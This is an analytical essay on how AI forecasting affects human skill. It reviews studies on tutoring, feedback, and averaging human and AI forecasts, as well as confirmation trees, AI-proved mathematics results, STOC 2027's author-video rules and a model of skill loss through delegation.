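An AI could question the analyst without giving a probability. It might ask which similar cases the analyst left out, or what news would lead the analyst to halve the estimate. This would require more of the analyst than reading an AI's explanation without a recommendation, because the analyst would have to supply and defend the reasons.

The nearest test of such a tool may be the school experiment in Turkey with GPT Tutor, a mathematics assistant that asked for a pupil's own work before giving hints. Pupils who used it scored about 5 points out of 100 higher on the unaided exam than pupils who used GPT Base, which would simply give answers. But the main analysis covered only 44 classes. When Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data with methods suited to so few classes, the 95% interval for GPT Tutor's advantage ran from −2 to 12 points.

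The reanalysis also weakens the experiment's best-known finding, that pupils who practised with GPT Base did 17% worse on the exam than pupils without AI. With the same correction, that difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.11). The estimated harm also shrinks from 5.4 points to 2.0 without the adjustment for differences between teachers. The gains during practice remain in the reanalysis, but the experiment is weaker evidence that ready answers harm learning than its published figures suggest.

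Talking with an AI can change people's beliefs for longer than a single lesson. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen with 375 people who strongly believed a popular myth about psychology. Some had a personalised conversation with an AI that tried to correct the myth, others read a textbook-style correction, and the rest talked to an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers measured how strongly people believed the myth on a scale from 0 to 100.

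Immediately afterwards, belief in the myth was 37 points lower after the corrective conversation than after the neutral one. Two months later the gap was 21 points, mainly because people in the neutral group believed the myth less by then. The corrective conversation reduced belief by only 10 points more than the textbook correction at first, and by 8 points more after two months, with an interval from about 1 to 16. An office might therefore get much of the benefit from a good written guide to common forecasting mistakes.

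In that experiment the AI had the right answer, but a forecasting AI has only an estimate, and its questions can reveal whether that estimate is higher or lower than the analyst's. If it keeps asking whether the analyst has considered the party's loss of its leader, the analyst will probably guess that the AI's probability is higher. Asking the same questions about every forecast would reveal less, but the questions would be less relevant.

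### Feedback on the person and the AI

People who get advice from an AI can learn its mistakes. In *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025) had medical students classify tissue samples. Some students worked with a simulated AI that was consistently wrong about one kind of difficult sample. All the students then worked alone. According to Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, the students who had used the AI got 26% of those difficult samples wrong, compared with 1% for those who had not. On evenly balanced samples, they chose the category that fitted the AI's bias 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the others.

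Feedback might prevent this by showing people when the AI is wrong. Cabitza and Vicente (2026) tested this idea with 289 medical students in a simulated diagnosis task. Seventy students received an AI's advice, 94 received advice along with the AI's confidence, and 57 were told after each case whether they and the AI had been right. The students then diagnosed 70 cases without AI, including 30 in which the right answer depended on a hidden diagnostic criterion.

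| Help during practice | Correct unaided, hidden criterion (30 cases) | Correct unaided, known criteria (40 cases) | Correct unaided, all 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 48.0% | 78.3% | 65.3% |
| Advice and the AI's confidence | 46.2% | 80.1% | 65.5% |
| Feedback on both | 55.8% | 74.2% | 66.3% |

Cabitza and Vicente concluded that feedback helped students learn the hidden criterion. On those cases, the feedback group did 7.8 percentage points better than the advice group (95% interval 0.5 to 15.1) and 9.6 points better than the group that also saw the AI's confidence (3.1 to 16.1).

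Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that the correct answer to every hidden-criterion case was "positive". Students who had become more likely to answer "positive" would have done better on these cases even if they had learned nothing about the criterion. They would also have made more mistakes on cases where the correct answer was "negative", which fits the feedback group's lower score on known criteria. Across all 70 cases, the feedback group averaged less than one more correct answer than either of the other groups. The experiment would have needed similar-looking negative cases to distinguish learning the criterion from answering "positive" more often.

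The comparison is also weaker because Cabitza and Vicente assigned students by birth month instead of at random. Birth month probably has little to do with diagnostic skill, so this matters less than the choice of test cases. The study shows that the kind of help people get can affect how they later decide alone, but it doesn't establish that feedback made them better at diagnosis.

A forecasting course would make the same mistake if it tested trainees only on coups that happened, because trainees who had only learned to give higher probabilities would seem to have improved. For live forecasts, once enough questions of a given type had resolved, an office could send analysts their own Brier scores and the AI's for that type, so they could see where the AI tends to fail.

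### Choosing help that builds skill

The same person may need an explanation on one question and no help on the next. In 2024 Buçinca and several colleagues tried to automate the choice of what help to show at each decision. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns which actions earn the most reward, and trained the program on data from earlier participants. The researchers could set it to maximise either people's accuracy at the time or how much they learned.

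The team tested the program in two experiments, with 316 and 964 people. The program succeeded when they set it to maximise accuracy, but when they set it to maximise learning, people learned significantly more in only some cases. A year later, in an experiment with 628 people, the team tried explaining why the AI's choice was better than the one the person would probably have made. Afterwards, people who had seen these explanations made better decisions alone than people who had seen ordinary ones, and they had been no less accurate while using the AI.

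A similar system for forecasters would need a quick measure of learning to maximise, but live forecasts take too long to resolve. If it used a rationale score instead, it might teach people to write high-scoring rationales without making them better forecasters. A better measure would be people's unaided performance on practice questions that have already resolved, scored against archived forecasts.

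## Combining human and AI forecasts made independently

An organisation can collect forecasts from its analysts and the AI separately, then average them once both are final. The average can be more accurate than the AI's forecast alone, even when the analyst is the weaker forecaster. If so, analysts' ability to forecast without AI improves current forecasts as well as serving as a fallback. The size of the improvement depends on how much more accurate the AI is than the analyst and on whether they make the same mistakes.

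### When a weaker forecast helps

Suppose an event has a true chance of 30%. An analyst forecasts 45% and an AI forecasts 20%. The analyst's forecast is too high and the AI's is too low, and their average, 32.5%, is closer to the truth than either. If the AI had forecast 40%, both would have been too high, and the average, 42.5%, would have been worse than the AI's forecast.

Error correlation is the degree to which two forecasters miss on the same questions in the same direction. It is 1 if their errors always rise and fall together and 0 if they are unrelated. Let h and a be the typical sizes of the human's and the AI's errors, measured from the event's true probability, and let r be the correlation between them. If neither forecaster leans too high or too low overall, the average of their forecasts has a mean squared error of

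(h² + a² + 2rha) / 4

Suppose an analyst's typical error is 0.25 and an AI's is 0.20, so their mean squared errors are 0.0625 and 0.04. The table shows the results of combining their forecasts with equal weights and with the best possible weights.

| Error correlation | Error of equal average | Error of best weighted average | Best weight on the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 39% |
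| 0.3 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 34% |
| 0.575 | 0.040 | 0.037 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 0.048 | 0.040 | 0% |

The equal average beats the AI only if the correlation is below 0.575. A better-weighted average can still gain a little from the analyst until the correlation reaches 0.8, which is the AI's typical error divided by the analyst's. Above that, the office would do best to ignore the analyst.

An office can make a similar check with Brier scores, which don't require knowing an event's true probability. The Brier score of an equally weighted average is the mean of the two forecasters' Brier scores minus a quarter of the average squared gap between their forecasts. The average therefore beats the AI as long as the analyst's Brier score is worse than the AI's by less than half that squared gap. If the analyst and the AI typically differ by 20 percentage points, the squared gap is 0.04, so the analyst's score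 can be up to 0.02 worse before averaging stops helping. With the best weights, it can be up to 0.04 worse. An analyst who nearly always agrees with the AI adds almost nothing, however accurate both are.

### Do people and models make the same mistakes?

AI models from different companies tend to get the same questions wrong. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The error correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the mean. Averaging three equally good forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.77 helps about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

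The correlation of 0.77 overstates how similarly the models misjudge events. Spiro measured errors from the outcome (0 or 1), so a surprising outcome makes every forecaster look wrong in the same direction. If each event had a true chance of 50%, and two forecasters made unrelated misjudgments of typically 10 percentage points, their errors would still have a correlation of 0.96. For the same reason, 0.77 can't be used directly in the example above. If chance added 0.1 to each forecaster's squared error there, the break-even correlation would be about 0.85 instead of 0.575.

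The models are also old. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro came out in 2024, and the three models' Brier scores of 0.16 to 0.18 were about twice the Metaculus crowd's 0.084. The problem remains with newer models. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) examined the trade-off between choosing accurate models and choosing ones that disagree, in a set that included Gemini 3 Pro. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) notes that forecasts from leading models can still be highly correlated. In Metaculus's Spring 2026 contest, teams of bots stopped improving at about ten members and got worse beyond that size.

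The correlation between a person's errors and the AI's matters more for an office deciding whether to keep its analysts' forecasts, but the evidence on it is poor. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.963 between GPT-5's errors and expert forecasters' errors on ForecastBench. But it also reports a mean squared error of 0.514 for the experts, about twice the error from answering 50% to every question. That is hard to believe of forecasters who did well on the same benchmark, so the correlation isn't safe to use.

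Byun and Wilder found a much lower correlation, 0.216, when people and GPT-5-mini predicted the results of 43 social-science experiments. Combining the two sets of predictions reduced the squared error by about 3% compared with the best use of the human predictions alone. When the researchers told the model to go against what forecasters would typically say, its predictions got worse, but the correlation became negative and the reduction in error from combining grew to about 6%. This illustrates how a less accurate forecaster can add more to a combined forecast, although some of the improvement may be luck because this prompt was the best of several.

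People who consult the same AI could also start to share its errors. Spiro looked for this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the forecasts the models later made, but they also moved towards the truth. After adjusting for that, Spiro estimated that the crowd moved 0.23 points for every 10 points between its old forecast and the models' forecast, which is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.36).

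The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect that small. Its 95% interval rules out a shift of more than about 0.7 points in 10, so wholesale copying is unlikely. But Spiro took the later crowd forecast from the first record after 1 February 2023, about two months after the launch, and compared it with models that nobody could use at the time. The crowd forecast is also a median, so a minority of copiers would hardly move it. The result is therefore weak evidence about forecasters who have used much better models every day for years.

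People and models can make the same errors without copying each other, because the models learned from human writing. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT existed, the crowd overestimated and underestimated much the same topics as the models later did (correlation 0.87), but this correlation is based on five topics and is not quite statistically significant. The resemblance disappeared on later questions, though with so few topics the change could easily be chance.

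An office can at least avoid adding to the overlap. Analysts who see the AI's number first will drift towards it, and novices in the lung-scan experiments came to share more errors after training with the same AI. Even an analyst who uses the AI only to collect articles will miss whatever it missed. The average benefits from a separate judgment only if somebody does at least some of the research without the AI.

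### Accepting agreement and settling disagreement

Some decisions need a yes or no, such as whether to plan for an election this year. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) test a rule for combining such judgments. A person and an AI decide independently. If they agree, the organisation accepts their answer. Otherwise, a second person, also deciding independently, breaks the tie.

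Suppose each person is right 70% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The tree can reach the right answer in three ways:

- The first person and the AI are both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.098.
- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.168.

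The total is 82.6%, slightly better than the AI alone and clearly better than the 78.4% that three people would get by majority vote. The second person works on only 38% of the questions.

The tree departs from the AI's answer only when both people disagree with it. It therefore beats the AI only if two people who agree are more likely to be right than the AI is. At 70% accuracy each, two independent people who agree are right about 84.5% of the time, so the tree stops helping once the AI's accuracy passes that level. If the people's unaided accuracy slipped to 60% and nobody noticed, the office would keep using a tree that was right only 74.4% of the time when the AI alone was right 80% of the time.

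Berger and colleagues applied the tree to existing data, including two sets of geopolitical forecasts by members of the public. They converted each probability into a yes or no.

| Data | Questions | Machine | Tree's lead over a three-person majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition | 52 | Statistical model | 10.4 points |
| ForecastBench | 422 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.5 points |

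The tree also needed fewer human judgments than the majority vote. But the machine alone beat the tree on both sets of forecasts and on the four other datasets, which covered skin cancer, faked videos and criminal rearrest. People's answers usually resembled other people's more than the machine's, so a second person was a less independent check on the first than the machine was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and a current system would presumably have a larger lead over the same people. Superforecasters might do better in the tree than the public did, but Berger and colleagues didn't test them.

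Reducing forecasts to yes or no also loses information. A 51% forecast from an analyst and a 95% forecast from an AI count as agreeing, although they would support very different plans. An office that needs probabilities could adapt the rule by averaging forecasts that are close together and asking for another independent forecast when they differ by, say, 25 points or more. Nobody seems to have tested that version.

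### What happens when people take advice instead

Most organisations give people the AI's answer and let them decide how to use it. This often helps the person. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, had 991 people answer six forecasting questions with an AI assistant. The researchers set up one group's assistant to give advice like a superforecaster's, and another's to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

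People with either of the better assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than the control group. Excluding one question that had an outsized effect on the results, the gain was 41% with the good assistant and 29% with the flawed one. Such swings are unsurprising with only six questions, and the large number of participants does little to reduce them.

Surprisingly, even the flawed assistant helped. Its numbers may have been better than most people's guesses, or discussing a question with a capable model may help regardless of the number it gives. The control group lacked both a strong model and numerical advice, so the trial can't separate these explanations. Schoenegger and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the assistants made people's forecasts too alike, which would have weakened the crowd's average. The trial first appeared in February 2024, so its assistants were far weaker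 than today's, and people may find it harder to disagree with a much better adviser.

The comparison with the control group shows how much the assistants helped people, but an organisation also needs to know how much the people added to the AI. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.60). GPT-4 alone scored 92%, yet the physicians gained almost nothing from having access to it. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so people were failing to use good AI advice before the latest models. The cases were written descriptions, which suit a language model better than real patients do.

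Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, covers experiments from many fields. Berger and colleagues summarise it as finding that people working with AI often do worse than the better of the two alone. The experiments predate the current generation of forecasting systems, but a larger AI lead would, if anything, make it harder for a person to improve on the AI.

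*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a second paper by the same team, suggests why advice disappoints. It compared advice with the confirmation tree on ten datasets from medicine, the detection of false information and other fields, though none from forecasting tournaments. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by an average of 4.45 percentage points (95% interval 3.73 to 5.27). The two methods differ in how they settle disagreements between a person and the AI.

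| When the first person disagrees with the AI | AI is right: final answer follows it | AI is wrong: final answer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The same person sees the AI's advice | 34% | 80% |
| A second person decides independently | 71% | 47% |

People who saw the AI's advice mostly kept their first answer, which helped when the AI was wrong but hurt their accuracy when it was right. The second person in the tree had no first answer to defend and sided with the AI more often. Because the AI was right in 77% of cases, this improved accuracy overall, but when the AI was wrong, the tree was about 12 points less accurate than showing people the advice. If an AI failed on a whole class of questions, people who kept their own answers would be the better safeguard.

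The comparison somewhat favours the tree, because it used a second person in 22% to 49% of cases and the advice method never did. The tree also depends on people being able to do the task alone. It did worse than advice in three of the comparisons where the AI also explained its advice, all from a task where unaided people were right only 51% of the time.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) reports a newer but much smaller test with forecasters, grouped by how they used AI models, including Gemini 3 Pro. On its scaled Brier score, where lower is better, people working alone averaged 14.7 and the models alone 5.5. The 24 people who mostly handed the work to an AI averaged 10.4. The nine who made a guess and then used AI to check it averaged 31.7, much worse than people with no AI.

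That seems to count against forecast-first designs, but nine people are far too few to settle the question, and weaker forecasters may have been more likely to work that way. A minority who worked more closely with the AI matched or beat the market's score of 3.5, and they also scored higher than other AI users on intellectual humility. Skilled people may be able to add something to an AI's forecasts by working with it, but the study is too small to show how many could learn to do so.

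### How large a lead is too large?

Averaging avoids the problem of people resisting advice, but it doesn't help if the human forecast is too inaccurate compared with the AI's. If their errors are uncorrelated, an equal average stops beating the AI once the person's typical error is 1.73 times the AI's. That threshold falls to 1.3 times if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and to 1.05 times if the correlation is 0.9.

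*AIA Forecaster* (2025), the technical report on an AI forecasting system of that name, gives an example on each side of the limit. The developers combined the system's forecasts with market prices, which pool the judgments of many traders. For each question, they chose the weights using all the other questions, then scored the combination on that one.

| Question set | AI's Brier score | Market's Brier score | Combined |
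|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Questions from busier markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |

On the first set, the AI was well ahead of the market, and adding the market price made its forecasts slightly worse. On the second set, the AI was a little behind, but the combination beat both. Adding a weaker forecaster can therefore improve a stronger one's forecasts, though here the weaker forecaster was the AI. The first result is uncertain, because the best weight for the market price could have been anything from 0 to 58%. A market is also a much stronger source than one analyst, so an analyst's forecasts would presumably stop helping at a smaller AI lead than a market's would.

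*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), a study of predictions about new ventures, found that no combination of a person and a model ranked the ventures better than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. But the researchers identified Gemini as the best model from the results. An organisation choosing a model in advance might have picked a worse one, and averaging would then have offered some protection.

AI currently has little or no lead over the best human forecasters, judging by the Forecasting Research Institute's finding of parity. When two forecasters are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts always helps unless their errors are identical, but the benefit may be small. With an error correlation of 0.9, averaging would reduce the mean squared error by 5%, which might not justify spending thousands of dollars on a superforecaster team.

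Ordinary forecasters are further behind. The Brier Index scores that Harford reported convert to Brier scores of about 0.138 for ordinary people and 0.097 for the best AI system. An equal average of the two forecasts would beat the AI only if they typically differed by at least 29 percentage points. With the best weights, a difference of 20 points would be enough. These thresholds are rough because the index adjusts for question difficulty, but they suggest that a typical analyst's forecast should get much less than half the weight on questions like ForecastBench's.

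An office rarely knows the best weight to give each forecast, so it may not know whether combining them will help. Byun and Wilder studied when to add an AI of unknown quality to a human forecast. They show that when the two forecasts' errors are positively correlated, a forecaster can be sure of gaining only if the AI is informative enough, and the human forecast inaccurate enough, to outweigh the shared errors. Something similar presumably applies to adding a person of unknown quality to an AI forecast.

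Giving the analyst a small fixed weight is a sensible compromise. In the example at the start of this section, a weight of one quarter would produce an error of 0.032 if the correlation were 0.3 and 0.043 if it were 0.9, compared with 0.04 for the AI alone. The office would get most of the possible gain in the first case and lose much less than with an equal average in the second. It could give analysts more weight on conditional questions or unusual local ones, where the AI's lead may be smaller, and reduce that weight if the scores showed the analysts weren't helping.

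## Research judgment when AI does much of the work

A research team can't average two ideas about what to study next the way an office can average two probabilities. Research still depends on forecasts, though scientists rarely state them as numbers. They choose a question because they expect the answer to matter, and a method because they expect it to work. When a result comes in, they judge whether it is wrong and, if it isn't, what it means. AI now does some of this work very well, most visibly in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

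### The parts of research judgment

The chromatic number of the plane is the smallest number of colours needed to colour every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that it was between four and seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out four colours with a network of 1,581 points, and in 2026 OpenAI's system ruled out five.

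Gasarch (2026), a computer scientist, says in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* that he assumed the system had searched for a larger network. Instead, it proved that any valid five-colouring would imply another with more regular coloured regions ("measurable" in a weak sense), and then proved that no valid five-colouring with such regions exists. Mathematicians had studied measurable colourings before, but using them to settle the question for all colourings was new. The AI found an approach that an expert didn't expect, though people had posed the question long ago.

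Experts can also misjudge how soon a problem will be solved. The Unique Games Conjecture concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch recalls that in January he expected a proof to take another 10 to 20 years. AI produced one about seven months later. One person's guess about one problem is weak evidence, but top forecasters made a similar mistake when they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem within the year. A doctoral student choosing a thesis problem now has to guess whether AI will solve it first.

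AI also helps find mistakes. In an experiment called *Automated Pre-Submission Feedback*, the organisers of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors an AI tool that looked for technical errors in papers they planned to submit to the 2026 conference. Proofs written in the language Lean can be checked more strictly, because a computer can verify every step.

People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant, as Gasarch points out. If someone accidentally described only the points of the plane with whole-number coordinates, Lean could correctly verify that two colours are enough, as on a chessboard. A person needs some knowledge of the problem to notice that this is the wrong theorem.

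Understanding a proof can take much longer than checking it. Gasarch says most of OpenAI's papers were hard to read, even for experts. AI can do part of the explaining too. His fellow blogger Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a clearer version of the Unique Games proof and got one. The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof with several leading experts and GPT-6 Astra, then explained it in two whiteboard talks. Scott Aaronson thinks she probably now understands it as well as anyone.

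Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), based on a meeting of 32 mathematicians, recommends giving people credit for this kind of work and putting less value on being first to prove something, especially when AI can produce the argument with little effort.

### Forecasting what a study will find

Outside mathematics, researchers usually have to run a study to learn whether an idea works. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) tested whether AI could predict a study's results from its plan, which economists often file publicly before they have any results. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of them about randomised experiments. A typical question asked how much a change to an online shop's prices would affect the share of visitors who bought something.

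The models read the plans without access to the web, and Vivalt used only results that first appeared after each model's training data ended. For GPT-6 Astra, the newest model, that left 862 questions from 21 papers. Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations (SD), which compare the size of an effect with the ordinary differences between people. The model's median error was 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for always predicting the average effect from the other papers.

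Much of this accuracy is possible because most effects are small. Always predicting zero gives a mean squared error of 0.040, predicting the other papers' average gives 0.035, and GPT-6 Astra's forecasts gave 0.021. The model's error was therefore about 39% lower than that of the average. This is a substantial gain, and the comparison did not favour the AI, because the average came from results that nobody would have had in advance.

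The models also estimated their own uncertainty reasonably well. Each gave ranges that should have contained the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time, and wider ranges generally went with larger errors.

Vivalt did not ask economists to forecast the same effects, so the study can't show whether AI predicts them better than the people who planned the experiments. Those people had also done part of the research by choosing what to test and which outcomes to measure. AI tended to forecast better from longer plans. Of the 14,103 questions that AI drafted from the plans, only about a tenth reached the main sample, mostly because the papers reported no result that clearly matched the question.

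Vivalt suggests concentrating research on questions where the AI's forecast is uncertain and the answer could change a policy. That would give AI a large part in choosing questions. Researchers would also seldom test its high-confidence forecasts, so errors in them could go unnoticed for years. A funder could guard against this by paying for a few studies chosen at random from those whose results the AI predicts with high confidence.

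### What researchers lose if they stop predicting

Researchers who can get such forecasts may stop making their own. There is little direct evidence on what would happen then, but having a prediction helps researchers catch errors. Suppose a tutoring programme appears to raise test scores by 0.6 SD. An economist who expected 0.1 will probably look for a mistake in the data, while one with no prediction may just write up the result.

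The alarm works better when the prediction is good. In an invented example, 5% of analyses contain a serious coding error, and half of those give results far from the prediction. If the predictor is good, only 4% of sound analyses give results that far away. The chance that a surprising result comes from an error is then

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.04) ≈ 40%

If the predictor is poor and is that far off in 20% of sound analyses, the chance falls to about 12%. An AI's forecast might therefore be a better warning sign than the researcher's own.

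But the researcher's own prediction also tests the researcher's beliefs. If the economist expected 0.1 and a sound study finds 0.4, some belief about tutoring was wrong, and the economist can try to work out which. If the AI alone had predicted 0.1, the economist would learn mainly that the AI was wrong. As with forecasts, this works best if the economist writes the prediction down beforehand.

A researcher may finish only a few studies in several years, but each study can test many predictions. Vivalt's papers, for example, supplied about 40 questions each. Outcomes within a study tend to rise and fall together, so these predictions would provide less feedback than 40 separate forecasting questions. Still, writing them down before looking at the AI's forecasts would take only an hour or two, far less time than running an experiment.

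### A conference that asks authors to explain

The organisers of STOC 2027 are trying to make authors understand what they submit. Authors may use AI but must disclose any substantive use. The organisers post the papers publicly with the authors' names, and nobody may be an author of more than five submissions. For each paper, at least one author must record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the problem, the result and the main ideas of the proof.

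In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC's programme committee says AI has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problems or why anyone cares about them. It adopted the policies because it feared a flood of submissions, many of them mediocre, and talks by authors who couldn't answer basic questions. It hopes that publishing papers under their authors' names will discourage unfinished drafts and make people stand behind their work.

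STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require the presenter to be visible and not AI-generated, but allow the use of AI to help prepare the slides and organise the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but a paper counts as withdrawn if its video never arrives.

The committee describes the paper as the main thing to judge, but the video instructions let reviewers reject a paper solely because of a poor talk. Before the instructions came out, Fortnow worried in Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026) that judging papers by their videos would hurt authors who aren't native English speakers and make unconscious bias worse. His objection is stronger now that a poor talk is enough for rejection.

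Fortnow broadly accepts the other rules but sees drawbacks. The limit of five could hurt students whose adviser works on many papers, and publishing early could lead authors to hold back preliminary results or use AI to extend them quickly. He would require every paper to state whether and how its authors used AI. Gasarch (2026), in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, asks what anyone is supposed to do with that information, since authors are already responsible for their papers and referees already have to look for errors.

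The only early result is the number of submissions. The two previous conferences received about 800 each, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or perhaps many more without new rules. STOC's public list shows 1,665, but this total doesn't show how many authors failed to send a video. The limit may have stopped some people from submitting many papers, but it doesn't prevent growth from many new authors submitting one paper each.

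The video rule looks feasible. If the 99 committee members divided the 1,665 videos of 25 minutes among themselves, each would have about seven hours to watch. It is less certain that the videos will show whether authors understand their work, because an author can rehearse and nobody interrupts with a question. It will also be hard to tell what effect each rule had, because the committee introduced them all at once and has no comparison group. Better evidence may come in June, when authors have to take questions from the audience.

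### Testing understanding when hiring

In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) quotes with approval a proposal from a group of theory faculty to test job candidates more strictly. Hiring committees would consider any number of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three from then on, chosen by the candidate. They would also test more thoroughly how well candidates understand those works, for example through a blackboard talk or a longer technical interview.

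The other evidence about candidates is becoming less useful. AI makes it easier to produce many papers, and author order doesn't show who did what because papers in this field list authors alphabetically. Fortnow expects candidates to word their AI disclosures carefully, perhaps misleadingly, once employers use those disclosures to judge people. Many recommendation letters now seem to be written by AI. He suggests that an AI interviewer could check what candidates understand, but suspects departments would feel uneasy about it.

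Some hiring committees and funders already limit the number of papers they consider. Huiberts writes in *The New Hiring/Job Search Meta* that every hiring committee she has served on in Europe asked candidates for three papers, and that German and Dutch research funders also set limits. But only one or two of the jobs she applied for had such a limit.

A blackboard interview is harder to prepare for than a video, because interviewers can ask what happens to a proof without one of its assumptions. But a candidate can learn to explain a proof that AI found, much as students learn proofs from textbooks. Explaining it shows a valuable understanding of the result, but not the ability to choose a good problem or guess which method will solve it. To test those abilities, interviewers could ask which open problem the candidate would work on next and why.

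The Harvard mathematicians want departments to reward people for posing new questions, but they also suggest that departments might accept research statements with no future plans during the transition. That is understandable, since AI may settle a plan's main problem within months. However, a research plan is one of the few places where candidates have to show how they choose questions. Without it, departments would see less of the part of research judgment that recent AI successes have tested least.

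When a manager asks an analyst to explain a forecast aloud, the explanation is weaker evidence than a mathematician's explanation of a proof. Someone who understands a proof that has passed every check understands why the result is true, but an analyst may clearly explain a bad forecast.

### Building a forecaster instead of forecasting

Some people in forecasting have already moved from making judgments to designing and checking the systems that make them. Dhawka and colleagues interviewed 15 builders of prize-winning bots, who could not correct a forecast during the tournament. The builders had to decide beforehand what their bot should read, how it should combine predictions and when they would look at its work.

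People could recognise some mistakes without any forecasting skill. One bot was nearly certain that Google's share price would pass a given level because it had done so before, although the question was about the future. Another read "May 25" as a date in an earlier year. Other faults were easy to miss. One builder's program sometimes garbled its instructions to the models, which still returned forecasts that were worse but not obviously broken.

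After the early stages, builders mostly checked forecasts that looked odd. One builder looked for forecasts far from the human crowd's and asked whether the bot was being "very smart or very dumb". Answering that takes judgment about the event itself, and some experienced forecasters made their own forecasts for comparison. The platform has since stopped giving bots the crowd's forecast, which makes the builder's own judgment more useful as a check. But as bots improve, an odd forecast is more likely to be right, and a builder who changes it may make it worse.

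It's unclear how much forecasting skill a bot builder needs. Two people with no forecasting experience had bots in the top ten. A builder who had forecast professionally used that experience to design a bot that combined 54 predictions per question, but it was among the less competitive in the group. Everyone interviewed had won a prize, so the study can't show how often people without experience fail.

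People who build forecasting bots have a harder time checking their work than mathematicians who use Lean to check proofs. One builder tested a bot on 30 to 100 past questions, at about $1 per question, and still found the results very noisy. Testing on past questions can also mislead, because a web page edited after the event may reveal the outcome.

### What is known about students and scientists

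There is very little direct evidence on whether scientists or doctoral students lose research skill, or never gain it. In *Healthy skepticism in AI*, Marai, Baaden and colleagues (2026) report seeing students and experts accept AI output without checking it, and students fail to learn to recognise patterns in data. The five authors teach and work in data visualisation, so their impressions deserve some weight. But they did not measure anyone's unaided skill, and teachers have often thought that new tools were making students worse.

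Some of their examples show a different problem, over-reliance. In 2025 they saw clinicians trust AI predictions that the team knew were wrong. The clinicians might have judged the same cases well without the AI.

Doctoral programmes must decide what to do without better evidence. Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026) brought together 24 mathematicians in September, and they offered recommendations as a starting point for each department's discussions. The experiment in which programmers learned less about a new code library when they had AI help is a more direct warning, but it lasted about an hour and tested a narrow technical skill. Learning to choose a research question takes years, and a student who chooses badly may not find out until the thesis is nearly finished.

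## Practice without AI and tests of unaided skill

Neither doctoral programmes nor forecasting offices know how much work people must do without AI to keep their skill, and the amount they actually do may shrink by itself. An analyst who delegates more forecasts to AI gets less practice and becomes worse at forecasting alone. The AI then looks better by comparison, so the analyst delegates even more.

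### A model of the loop

Huang and Vishnoi (2026) express this loop in two equations in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*. Let s be a person's skill, a the AI's skill and p the share of tasks the person delegates, all on a scale from 0 to 1.

rate of change of s = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − Dps]

rate of change of p = Kp(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the first equation, people learn from the tasks they do themselves, and they learn more the further they are from full skill. They forget when they delegate tasks, at a rate set by D. In the second equation, (1 − s)² is the person's expected error and (1 − a)² is the AI's. People delegate more when the AI's error is smaller than their own, and K sets how quickly they respond. The factors s(1 − s) and p(1 − p) keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1.

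If p never changes, skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Dp) wherever it started. But when people adjust p to their results, they end up either fully skilled and delegating nothing, or unskilled and delegating everything. The starting point decides which. For a person exactly as skilled as the AI, the tipping point is

p = (1 − a)/(1 − a + Da)

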